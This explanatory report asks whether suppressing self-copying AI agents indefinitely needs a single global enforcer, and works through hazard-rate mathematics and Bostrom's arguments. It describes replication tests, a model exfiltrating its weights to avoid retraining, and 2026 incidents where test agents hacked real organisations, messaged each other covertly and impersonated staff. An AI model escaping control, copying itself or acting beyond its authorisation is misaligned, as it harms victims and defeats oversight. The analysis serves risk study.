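# Does policing AI replicators indefinitely require a singleton?

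## What is an AI replicator, and what is a singleton?

An AI replicator is an AI system that can copy itself onto new computers and keep itself running without its developer's permission. A singleton is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If AI replicators become able to survive on the open internet, someone will have to keep finding and removing them, possibly for as long as computers exist. Some authors argue that only a worldwide enforcer that nobody can resist could do this permanently, and that such an enforcer would amount to a singleton. Others think that strong defences, treaties or several enforcers monitoring one another could do it, or that a worldwide enforcer would be as dangerous as the replicators.

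### How an AI system copies itself

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. To act on a computer, it needs software to run it and a harness, a program that turns the model's output into commands and feeds the results back. A model with a harness is an agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent putting a complete working replica of these parts (its weights, application code and runtime environment) on other machines without human supervision.

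Replication takes more than copying files. Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, split the task into four abilities in RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025. The agent must obtain resources, get its weights out of wherever its developer keeps them, install itself on new computers, and stay there for a long time. Getting the weights out is no obstacle for an "open-weight" model, because its developer has published them and anyone can download them.

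The resources a replicator needs are mostly computing power. It always depends on other people's hardware, which it can rent or take over. To rent, it has to earn or steal money, and some providers also ask for proof of identity. Taking over a machine avoids the rental fee, but the machine has to be powerful enough to run the model, and its owner may notice.

An AI can be a replicator regardless of who wanted it to copy itself. A criminal or a state could release one on purpose, or an agent could start copying itself on its own initiative. In the second case it is also a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it. Researchers therefore distinguish capability, whether a system could replicate if it tried, from propensity, whether it does try. The results on capability are much further along.

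### What the tests have found

In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do unaided, described the danger as "rogue replication". In METR's scenario, as summarized by Longterm Wiki, agents acquire resources, evade shutdown and potentially grow to the equivalent of millions of human workers. METR thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden clusters of such agents, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written digest and therefore a weak source. METR nevertheless gave low priority to a special test threshold for replication, preferring to measure general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

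RepliBench, published the next year by Black and colleagues, tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. It concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving fast. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of passing within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. AISI later reported that measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. However, RepliBench tested the components separately, and a model that can do each one may still fail to combine them.

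Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server with a planted weakness and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate over all runs was about 15%. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

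The small Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of the runs it did not refuse, and needed only one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. In a separate demonstration, it moved along a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

Experts dispute how far these results apply to the open internet. Each server had a single easy flaw and no protective software, and the agents had its address from the start. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less dramatic results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Watkins, one of the experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that moving a very large model is nothing like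 moving a small computer worm, and he did not think that something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could currently replicate. Air and colleagues concede much of this. They say the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely to be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, which they did not test.

Five months later, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined whether a replicator could do without such servers altogether in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They considered cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes, which are numerous and often poorly secured. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), small by current standards, got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the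 individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests. The simplification included removing some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Extrapolating from past progress, Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, with small replicators possible soon after. They expected such a replicator to be slow, taking days to double in number.

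That same month, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies they judged relevant pointed in opposite directions. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it does not include the jump that Palisade measured. But their broader concern that results from artificial test settings may not carry over to real deployment also applies to the newer experiments.

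Roughly speaking, by early December 2026 several models could make working copies of themselves in the lab, but nobody had shown one sustaining itself outside it. According to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian account of a TechCrunch report, researchers still saw steady access to servers, and the money for it, as major obstacles.

Propensity to replicate is harder to establish. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, tried to exfiltrate its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in the control condition. Another group found that over half the models it tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. Both experiments were designed to provoke the behaviour, and Air and colleagues acknowledge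 that current systems may have no lasting drive to replicate. That is little reassurance for a regime meant to work indefinitely, since a person can give an open-weight model the motive.

### From single programs to lineages

A company can stop a misbehaving program on its own servers by switching it off, but no single switch stops a replicator that has reached other people's machines. Air and colleagues conclude that containment at one point fails, so defenders must disable every copy. Defenders therefore have to deal with a lineage, meaning a replicator together with all its copies and altered descendants.

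Whether a lineage grows depends on *R*, the number of working copies that one copy makes before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infections. The lineage tends to grow if *R* is above one and to die out if *R* is below one. If a copy has time for *n* attempts and each succeeds with probability *p*, then *R* = *n* × *p*.

Palisade reports that one replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before a company detects an intruder, which leaves time for 240 to 480 attempts. In the Palisade variant where each copy launched the next attack itself, about 6% of runs succeeded, which would make *R* somewhere between 14 and 29. This estimate assumes an endless supply of undefended servers with the right chips, so it is not a forecast. If a copy can find only ten of them, *R* falls to 0.6. Still, a low success rate gives little protection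 when a copy can make hundreds of attempts, and a defender can lower *R* by shortening the time a copy survives or reducing the number of machines open to it.

A lineage of perfect copies is conceivable. Digital copies can be exact, and Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that error correction might let advanced AI systems preserve complicated goals indefinitely. But replicators can also vary. In Palisade's runs, the agents set up each replica a little differently, and some downloaded the weights from a public site instead of copying them from the machine they were on. A capable agent might also move to another model, or train a smaller one to imitate itself, to fit on cheaper hardware. Different people can also release different replicators.

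Once copies differ in ways that affect how long they last or how fast they spread, and pass those differences on, natural selection follows. The kinds that spread faster or hide better become a larger share of the total, even if no copy wants this. Assadi argues that digital minds in general, which could easily copy themselves and be modified to suit their tasks, would evolve quickly under uncontrolled competition, and that their goals could drift towards something almost nobody would have chosen. The evolutionary argument for a singleton starts from the same point.

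A defender has to push *R* below one for every variety of replicator, not just on average, because a single variety with *R* above one will eventually make up most of the population. The defender's own methods also drive selection. If investigators find copies by one telltale sign, the survivors will be those that lack it, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind.

Replicators can also recover after defenders remove nearly all of them. Suppose a lineage of 1,000 copies doubles every three days, in line with the "days" that Zhou and Freeman expect, and defenders remove 999 of them. The last copy needs ten doublings, or about a month, to restore the population. Even if defenders removed that copy too, somebody could start again from the published weights, which would still be online.

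### The escapes of 2026

In 2026, agents got out of their makers' control by breaking into other organisations' systems, but they did not found lineages. In the best-known case, between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. In its *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour, METR (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. METR thought that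 they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked.

The victim announced the attack four days before the agents' owner discovered that they were responsible. Anthropic was also late to discover what its models had done. On 30 July it disclosed that three of them had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

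The British government's AI testers at AISI also had an incident that week. AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times on several models, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour.

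Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* ("An innocent assistant?") reports that Trajectory Labs, a testing contractor, gave agents the impossible task of finding the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and ordered them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of the agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark. Epoch's staff spotted the traffic and set up a decoy and a message line. The agents sent 487 messages through the line in three hours, some of them posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch had not independently verified this.

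A developer, a government institute and a small contractor were each the source of an unintended escape within four months. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, discussing a May 2026 METR report, adds AI companies' internal systems as another possible source. In his reading, models there already have the means, motive and opportunity for small unauthorised deployments. The motive comes from training that rewards them for appearing to solve a problem by whatever route they find. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute likewise told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be most likely where a company has already set up machines to run powerful models. Preventing replicators by monitoring their possible sources would therefore mean watching a fairly large number of places, even without counting people who would release one deliberately.

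In all these cases, the people who owned or were running the agents could stop them. According to Albeu, engineers had so far contained such incidents by switching the models off. That works while the agents run on their owner's machines. Once copies run elsewhere, the owner can switch off only some of them, and the question becomes who has the authority and the power to switch off the rest.

### Bostrom's singleton

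One answer is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member.

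An agency is a singleton only if no rival can reach it, so its domain need not be one planet. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach. Several singletons could also coexist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom's examples of singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart, and a human mind transferred to a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. Other examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept the same basic values, they and their values would together form an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code that spread everywhere because it was self-enforcing might also form one. Its followers would favour other followers, and with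 enough followers and good enough monitoring, holdouts would find it in their own interest to join.

A singleton need not control everyone's lives. It could contain many different independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, so subtly that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom describes world government as only one of many types of singleton. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He also thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and warned that a bad one would put the whole civilisation at risk.

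This breadth matters for policing AI replicators. Suppose every state has signed a treaty that forbids them, monitoring catches every breach, and each state finds it worthwhile both to comply and to punish those that don't. No government has given up its army or its right to tax. It is unclear whether this world has a singleton. It might, since the treaty works by the same mechanism as the self-enforcing moral code. But Bostrom required the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society, and a treaty on one subject may not be. The two powers don't settle the question either, because enforcement protects the treaty against breach, which looks something like supremacy, but the treaty controls neither taxation nor territory.

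Two people could agree on every fact about this treaty and still disagree about whether policing AI replicators "requires a singleton", because they use the word differently. A loose definition can also make the claim trivially true. Bostrom writes that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, but not that anything that solves such a problem is a singleton. If we assume the latter, permanently suppressing AI replicators requires a singleton by definition, which doesn't tell us whether anyone has to rule.

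Assadi encounters the same unclear boundary when he distinguishes a world government from strong coordination among many governments, which he treats as separate ways humanity might keep competition from deciding its future. For "government" he starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state, a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force in a territory. In a footnote, he considers the United States between 1781 and 1789, under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that bound the thirteen former colonies before the present constitution took effect. Its common congress could not levy taxes and depended on the states for money and soldiers. Assadi finds it unclear whether this was one state or many by Weber's test, and says that a similar confederation covering the whole world would be just as hard to classify.

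His remark is about states, but the same difficulty applies to singletons. Bostrom's criterion of power over taxation would count against calling such a confederation a singleton. If its members reliably acted together against every common threat, that would count in favour.

### Singleton and single enforcer

Bostrom's "singleton" covers both a perfect treaty and a world dictatorship, so this report keeps his broad meaning for that word and adds a narrower term. A "single enforcer" is one body, human or AI, that can find and stop forbidden AI anywhere and that no one else can resist. Deciding whether a singleton exists can involve judgements about values, codes and what counts as an agency. A single enforcer exists if one body would win even if all the others together tried to stop it. The examples are classified under the two terms as follows.

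| Arrangement | Singleton in Bostrom's sense? | Single enforcer? |
|---|---|---|
| World dictatorship | Yes | Yes |
| Democratic world republic with a police force that no one can resist | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligent machine that only guarantees security | Yes | Yes |
| Universal, self-enforcing moral code | Yes | No |
| Self-enforcing treaty limited to AI replicators | Arguable | No |
| Worldwide confederation like the United States of 1781–89 | Unclear | No |
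| Several great powers with no common rules | No | No |

A single enforcer will in practice be a singleton, or could become one whenever it chose. If no one can resist it, it already has the power to defend its supremacy that Bostrom's definition requires, and little would stop it from taking control of taxes or borders. For that reason, the superintelligent machine in the table belongs with the dictatorship, however little it interferes. But a singleton doesn't need a single enforcer. The moral code, for example, produces a singleton in which no one holds irresistible force.

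The claim that lasting control of AI replicators requires a singleton therefore has two versions. The weaker is that the world must somehow act as a unit on replicators, which a treaty that never failed might achieve. The stronger is that a particular body must have the power to overrule everyone else.

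## Why would a small yearly risk not be good enough?

Both versions of the claim are about lasting control, which is harder to achieve than control in any one year. A regime might stop almost every AI replicator and still leave a small chance of catastrophe each year. If that chance never shrinks, a catastrophe will almost certainly happen eventually.

### How yearly risks add up

The hazard rate, written λ(*t*), is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens at time *t*, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe here means harm from a lineage that civilisation never recovers from, since people can rebuild after a lesser disaster and learn from it. The chance of getting through a very short stretch of time d*t* is 1 − λ(*t*)d*t*. Surviving until time *T* means getting through every such stretch in turn, so the chances multiply, and their product is

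*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(*t*) d*t*)

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this formula to catastrophes caused by technology. The integral is the total hazard up to time *T*. The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if this total stays below some fixed limit however large *T* becomes. The table shows the result for five possible paths, with *t* in years.

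| Hazard per year | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving every 50 years | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 1% ÷ (1 + *t*) | 93% | 91% | 0 |
| 1% ÷ (1 + *t*)² | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0 at first, rising by 0.001 percentage points a year | 0.7% | practically 0 | 0 |

The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the yearly chance of human extinction at a constant 0.1%, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism*. At that rate, civilisation has a 90% chance of lasting a century, so a government that plans a few decades ahead would hardly notice the problem.

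A hazard that starts ten times higher but keeps halving is far safer in the long run, because it adds up to only 0.72. The total risk is what matters, and it can stay small even if the yearly risk never reaches zero. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* describes an argument for abolishing nuclear weapons on the grounds that even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. But a 1% risk that halved every year would add up to 2%, leaving a 98% chance of never having a nuclear war.

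A hazard can also keep falling, but too slowly to leave any chance of surviving for ever. If it falls as *c*/(1 + *t*), the total up to time *T* is *c* × ln(1 + *T*), which grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures cut the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)² while advancing technology raises it in proportion to (1 + *t*)*ᵏ*. The total over all time is finite if *k* is below one and infinite otherwise. With replicators, better defences might similarly lower the hazard while stronger models and cheaper hardware raise it.

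If defences fall behind, the hazard rises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a hazard proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so when consumption grows exponentially the hazard rises in a straight line, as in the table's last row. In another version of the model, the hazard levels off at a ceiling, which in the long run is as fatal as any constant risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if technological progress stops at a level where the hazard is positive, the hazard stays positive for good. A worldwide freeze that held the replicator risk at 0.1% a year would therefore follow the first row of the table.

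### Where the yearly risk comes from

One can split the yearly hazard into four factors. The breakdown is this report's own, and its numbers are round figures chosen for illustration:

hazard = sources × escapes per source per year × share missed × chance that a missed lineage becomes catastrophic

A source is any place where a replicator could escape or somebody could release one. Suppose there are 100 sources and each has one escape every ten years, or ten escapes a year in total. If defenders miss 1% of them, one lineage gets past them every ten years. If 1% of those become catastrophic, the hazard is 100 × 0.1 × 1% × 1% = 0.1% a year. Ten escapes a year is not far-fetched, since four organisations reported agents getting out of their control in 2026, although none of those agents founded a lineage.

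There could be many more sources. If a million people had the weights and hardware to release a replicator, and one in 10,000 of them did so each year, there would be 100 escapes a year. With the other figures unchanged, the hazard would be 1% a year, and civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a century.

Since the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the hazard. If the 0.1% yearly risk halved every 50 years, the chance of surviving forever would be about 93%, whichever factor caused the decline. Restrictions on hardware could reduce the number of sources. Better isolation, or models with no tendency to escape, could reduce the escapes from each source. Better monitoring would reduce the share missed, and well-protected infrastructure would make a missed lineage less likely to do irreparable damage.

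A single enforcer would work mainly by reducing the share missed. Showing that only a single enforcer could keep the world safe therefore requires showing that nobody else could make the share missed small enough, and that the other factors can't fall fast enough to compensate. It isn't enough to show that each alternative would fail on its own, because their effects multiply. For example, if treaties cut the number of sources tenfold and defences cut the chance of catastrophe tenfold, the hazard would fall a hundredfold.

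The hazard can also rise even as defenders miss a smaller share, for example if the share missed halves every 50 years while the number of sources doubles every 35.

### When failures are linked

Multiplying the average of each factor gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently. Suppose every defender uses the same detector, which catches every escape in 99 years out of 100 and none in the other. The average share missed is still 1%. In the bad year, ten lineages go uncaught, each with a 1% chance of becoming catastrophic, so the chance of catastrophe that year is 9.6%. Averaged over the century, this is just under 0.1% a year, almost the same as before.

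A shared flaw does more damage if the same blindness also prevents defenders from containing the lineages afterwards. Each lineage might then have a 50% chance of becoming catastrophic. That would make a catastrophe in the bad year almost certain and raise the average hazard to 1% a year, ten times the original estimate.

If 100 escapes arrive together once every ten years instead of ten every year, the hazard barely changes as long as defenders still miss only 1% of them. But if the rush overwhelms defenders and they miss 10%, the hazard again rises to about 1% a year. Such clusters are realistic, since about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

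Shared flaws also undermine backup systems. Two monitors that each miss 10% of escapes will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if shared software makes them miss the same ones. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out the mathematics for anything that survives as long as one copy does. If each of *N* independent copies has a chance μ of being lost in a given period, the chance of losing them all is μ*ᴺ*. Any fixed number of copies will eventually be lost, but there is a chance that some copy always survives if the number grows with the logarithm of time, provided it grows fast enough and someone keeps replacing lost copies.

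The same reasoning applies to independent monitoring bodies if a catastrophe requires all of them to fail in the same year. If each fails one year in ten, it would be enough to add a new body every time the regime's age increases fivefold. Policing replicators forever would then take increasing effort, but the increases would become rarer.

The mathematics still works if some bodies share a weakness. In Sandberg and Armstrong's example, a group of copies whose fates are perfectly linked counts as a single copy, so ten monitors, five of which run the same software, are as good as six independent ones. But a constant risk that hits every copy at once defeats the scheme. Eubanks (2008) shows in *Survival Strategies* that any fixed yearly chance of losing everything reduces the chance of surviving for ever to zero, however many copies there are. If all the monitors had even a 0.01% chance per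 year of failing together and causing a catastrophe, civilisation would have at most a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks of this kind to dominate in practice. Engineers who store digital records therefore follow the advice of ACM Queue, a computing magazine, to audit copies frequently and keep them in separate "failure domains", places that no single foreseeable disaster would hit together.

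Both papers are about accidents, but a replicator can look for a weakness that all its opponents share, and natural selection will favour lineages that happen to exploit one. Identical defences are therefore probably worse than the calculations suggest.

Eubanks distinguishes two ways to last, being many and being smart. A lineage with many varieties can last because a purge that kills most of them may spare a few. A single enforcer has no spare copies, so it has to be smart, which for Eubanks means predicting its environment better and better. The total hazard also includes the enforcer's own yearly chance of failing.

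The years may not be independent either. The Strategist objects to comparing nuclear war to a repeated coin toss, because one year's danger can change the next year's odds. War was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962. Similarly, a frightening escape could lead governments to tighten controls, but it could also show other people how to cause one. The survival formula allows for both effects, but λ then depends on what has already happened, so nobody can infer it directly from the record of quiet years.

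### Can the risk keep falling?

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the same problem for all dangers together in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risks, which are those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He calls the goal existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, a forum post that quotes him, gives his example. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.5%. Ord recommends a "risk budget" for the whole future, shared among the generations. The budget covers unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction, so the risk of a tyrannical enforcer would count against it too.

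Ord thinks a steady decline in yearly risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds. Some actions, such as building institutions that manage risk, reduce the danger for many centuries at once, so it could keep falling with constant effort. There may also be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. Whether this optimism applies to AI replicators depends on whether defenders' work accumulates. A security flaw stays fixed once people repair it everywhere, but evolving lineages may keep finding new ones.

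Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the yearly risk to decline. As a society becomes richer, extra consumption matters less to it and it has more to lose, so a sensible planner spends more on safety. The risk could then rise at first and fall later, even if technology never stops becoming more dangerous. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they add that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive. Their argument relies on good policy, but each country has a reason to leave the work of suppressing replicators to others, because it benefits even if it contributes nothing.

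Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that anyone has shown such a fall is coming, and argues that without it, reducing a high risk now is worth much less than people assume. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, however high the risk was. Halving it is worth half a century, because humanity would still face a 20% risk in every later century.

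The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. *High risk, low reward* calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably not survive it. Thorstad therefore thinks the case for an astronomically large benefit depends on the dangerous period being short and the later risk being very low.

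By the same reasoning, a regime that policed AI replicators for a century and then collapsed would achieve little if the danger afterwards remained high. Replicators are also only one danger among several. If they posed a 0.1% risk each year and all other dangers together posed another 0.1%, eliminating replicators for good would raise the chance of surviving 1,000 years from 14% to 37%, but the chance of surviving for ever would still be zero.

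A supporter of a singleton could cite Thorstad's argument, since a singleton might permanently reduce many dangers. *High risk, low reward* leaves open whether AI could do this by putting civilisation under a single entity, but gives a reason to doubt that political unity alone would be enough. China and India each contain over 15% of the world's population, so a single actor representing everyone would have less than seven times as much reason as either of them to reduce existential risk, which is far short of what is needed. This calculation covers only motivation, and a world government might also be able to find replicators in places that no single country can search.

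*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies to Thorstad that some dangers do not recur every year. Humanity may face the arrival of artificial superintelligence only once, and most of the risk may be over if humanity survives it. The post accepts that some risk might remain unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. It gives a 5% or 10% chance that something, possibly a benign singleton, will secure humanity's long-term survival. In reply to a commenter, the author called these numbers a subjective judgement.

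Another point in the post weakens the inference from a yearly risk to eventual doom. Some suspected dangers may not be real, and waiting longer doesn't make an unreal danger more likely to strike. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no lineage could ever become catastrophic, and a 10% chance that each missed lineage has one chance in ten of doing so. On average a missed lineage still has a 1% chance of becoming catastrophic, and the hazard in the first year is still 0.1%. But civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving for ever, whereas a known constant hazard of 0.1% a year would leave it no chance. The 0.1% is an average of a 90% chance of no hazard and a 10% chance of a hazard of 1% a year.

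### Does the policing have to last for ever?

No regime has to last for ever, because the future of life is probably finite. *What is existential security* notes that a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years. Under the slowest of the falling hazards in the table, a regime would eventually fail, but its chance of survival would take about 10³⁰ years to fall to half, far longer than anyone could plan for.

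Even a small yearly risk adds up, so the longer the period, the lower the risk must be. To keep the total chance of catastrophe at about 10%, a constant yearly risk could be no higher than about 0.1% over a century, 0.01% over 1,000 years or 0.001% over 10,000 years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) calculates that even a one-in-100-million chance of humanity lasting a billion years requires a risk of less than two in a million per century.

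A reasonable target for the yearly risk from replicators is the risk from natural dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural dangers have a less than 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. Reducing the replicator risk far below that level would add little safety unless people also reduced the natural dangers. By this measure, a yearly risk of 0.1% is at least 870 times too high.

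Policing for a limited period would be enough if the hazard fell quickly afterwards. If the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year for a century and then halved every 50 years, the chance of surviving forever would be about 84%. An enforcer might then be needed only temporarily. But time alone won't lower the hazard, because published weights don't expire. Something has to improve during that century, such as the security of ordinary computers. Otherwise the danger when policing stops will be at least as great as when it began, and probably greater, because more people will own hardware that can run a replicator.

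## Why do some authors conclude that only one global enforcer would suffice?

If nothing else lowers the danger from AI replicators, someone has to keep it low for as long as people own computers. A few authors doubt that separate governments and companies could do this. They started from different worries: evolution that nobody steers, inventions that let a few people do enormous damage, and war between powerful AIs. None of them wrote mainly about AI replicators. The conclusion that one body must be able to overrule everyone else comes from combining their arguments, because none of them spells out every step.

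### Competition that nobody steers

The oldest of these arguments concerns slow displacement. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined a future in which some agents spend part of their time and wealth on things they value for their own sake, such as friendship, art or play, while others spend everything on competing and multiplying. If nothing interferes, the second group crowds out the first, and civilisation could stay complex and productive while losing everything that made it worth having.

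A small difference in growth rate is enough for pure competitors to become dominant. Suppose they and the others start in equal numbers, and the pure competitors grow by 10% a year and the others by 9%. After 1,000 years there are over 9,000 pure competitors for every one of the others. Assadi describes an extreme case, which he credits to Bostrom, in which digital minds lose the ability to have conscious experiences because consciousness doesn't help them compete.

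Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes what evolution rewards, such as a tax that takes away the pure competitors' extra percentage point. Where governments levied it, the two kinds would keep their shares of the population. But if one region refused, its competitors would keep growing at 10% and eventually make up most of the world's population, unless the other regions could keep them out. The policy therefore has to apply everywhere. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom adds that some coordination problems "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies at the top level.

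Removing copies of AI replicators serves the same purpose as the tax. A lineage shrinks where defenders remove its copies and grows where they don't, so a gap in coverage can undo the work done elsewhere. This is a good reason to cover the whole world, but a weaker reason to have one body do it, because an agreement by every region to impose the same tax would work just as well while it held.

### The vulnerable world

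In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) turned to sudden destruction, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point have capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, lists the three elements of this condition as limited capacity for preventive policing, limited capacity for global governance, and diverse motivations. Diverse motivations matter because some actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves.

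*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay, reports that Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Civilisation could recover from some disasters of that size, so his threshold is lower than the permanent catastrophe in the hazard calculations above.

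Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, reducing the variety of human motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He calls giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising". Changing people's motives would have to succeed almost completely. Suppose 1,000 people want to destroy civilisation and each has a 1% chance of managing it. The chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%, and persuading half of them to give up only lowers it to 99.3%. Reducing it to about 10% would require dissuading 990 of the 1,000.

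That leaves policing, which stops individuals and small groups, and governance, which restrains states and can extend policing to countries that can't or won't do it. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require much greater capacities for both.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is the "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison design in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" that transmits encrypted audio and video. The system would look for signs of forbidden activity so that the authorities could intervene before anyone completed it. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a mailing-list post that reports his estimate secondhand, puts the price at $140 a tag and the cost of equipping everyone at less than 1% of global GDP. For eight billion people, that price comes to about $1.1 trillion.

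The tags monitor people, but an escaped lineage runs on machines. A tag might reveal somebody preparing to release a replicator, but not an agent that began copying itself inside a company's servers, or the copies already running on television boxes. For AI replicators, the equivalent would be to monitor every computer able to run one, which the $140 estimate doesn't cover.

Bostrom calls protection against a wide range of dangers a considerable reason for wanting strong surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. He also discusses the drawbacks, so he claims less than his critics sometimes suppose. When a reader of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* pointed this out, its author accepted the correction and noted that Bostrom's case is "pro tanto", meaning one consideration to be weighed against others.

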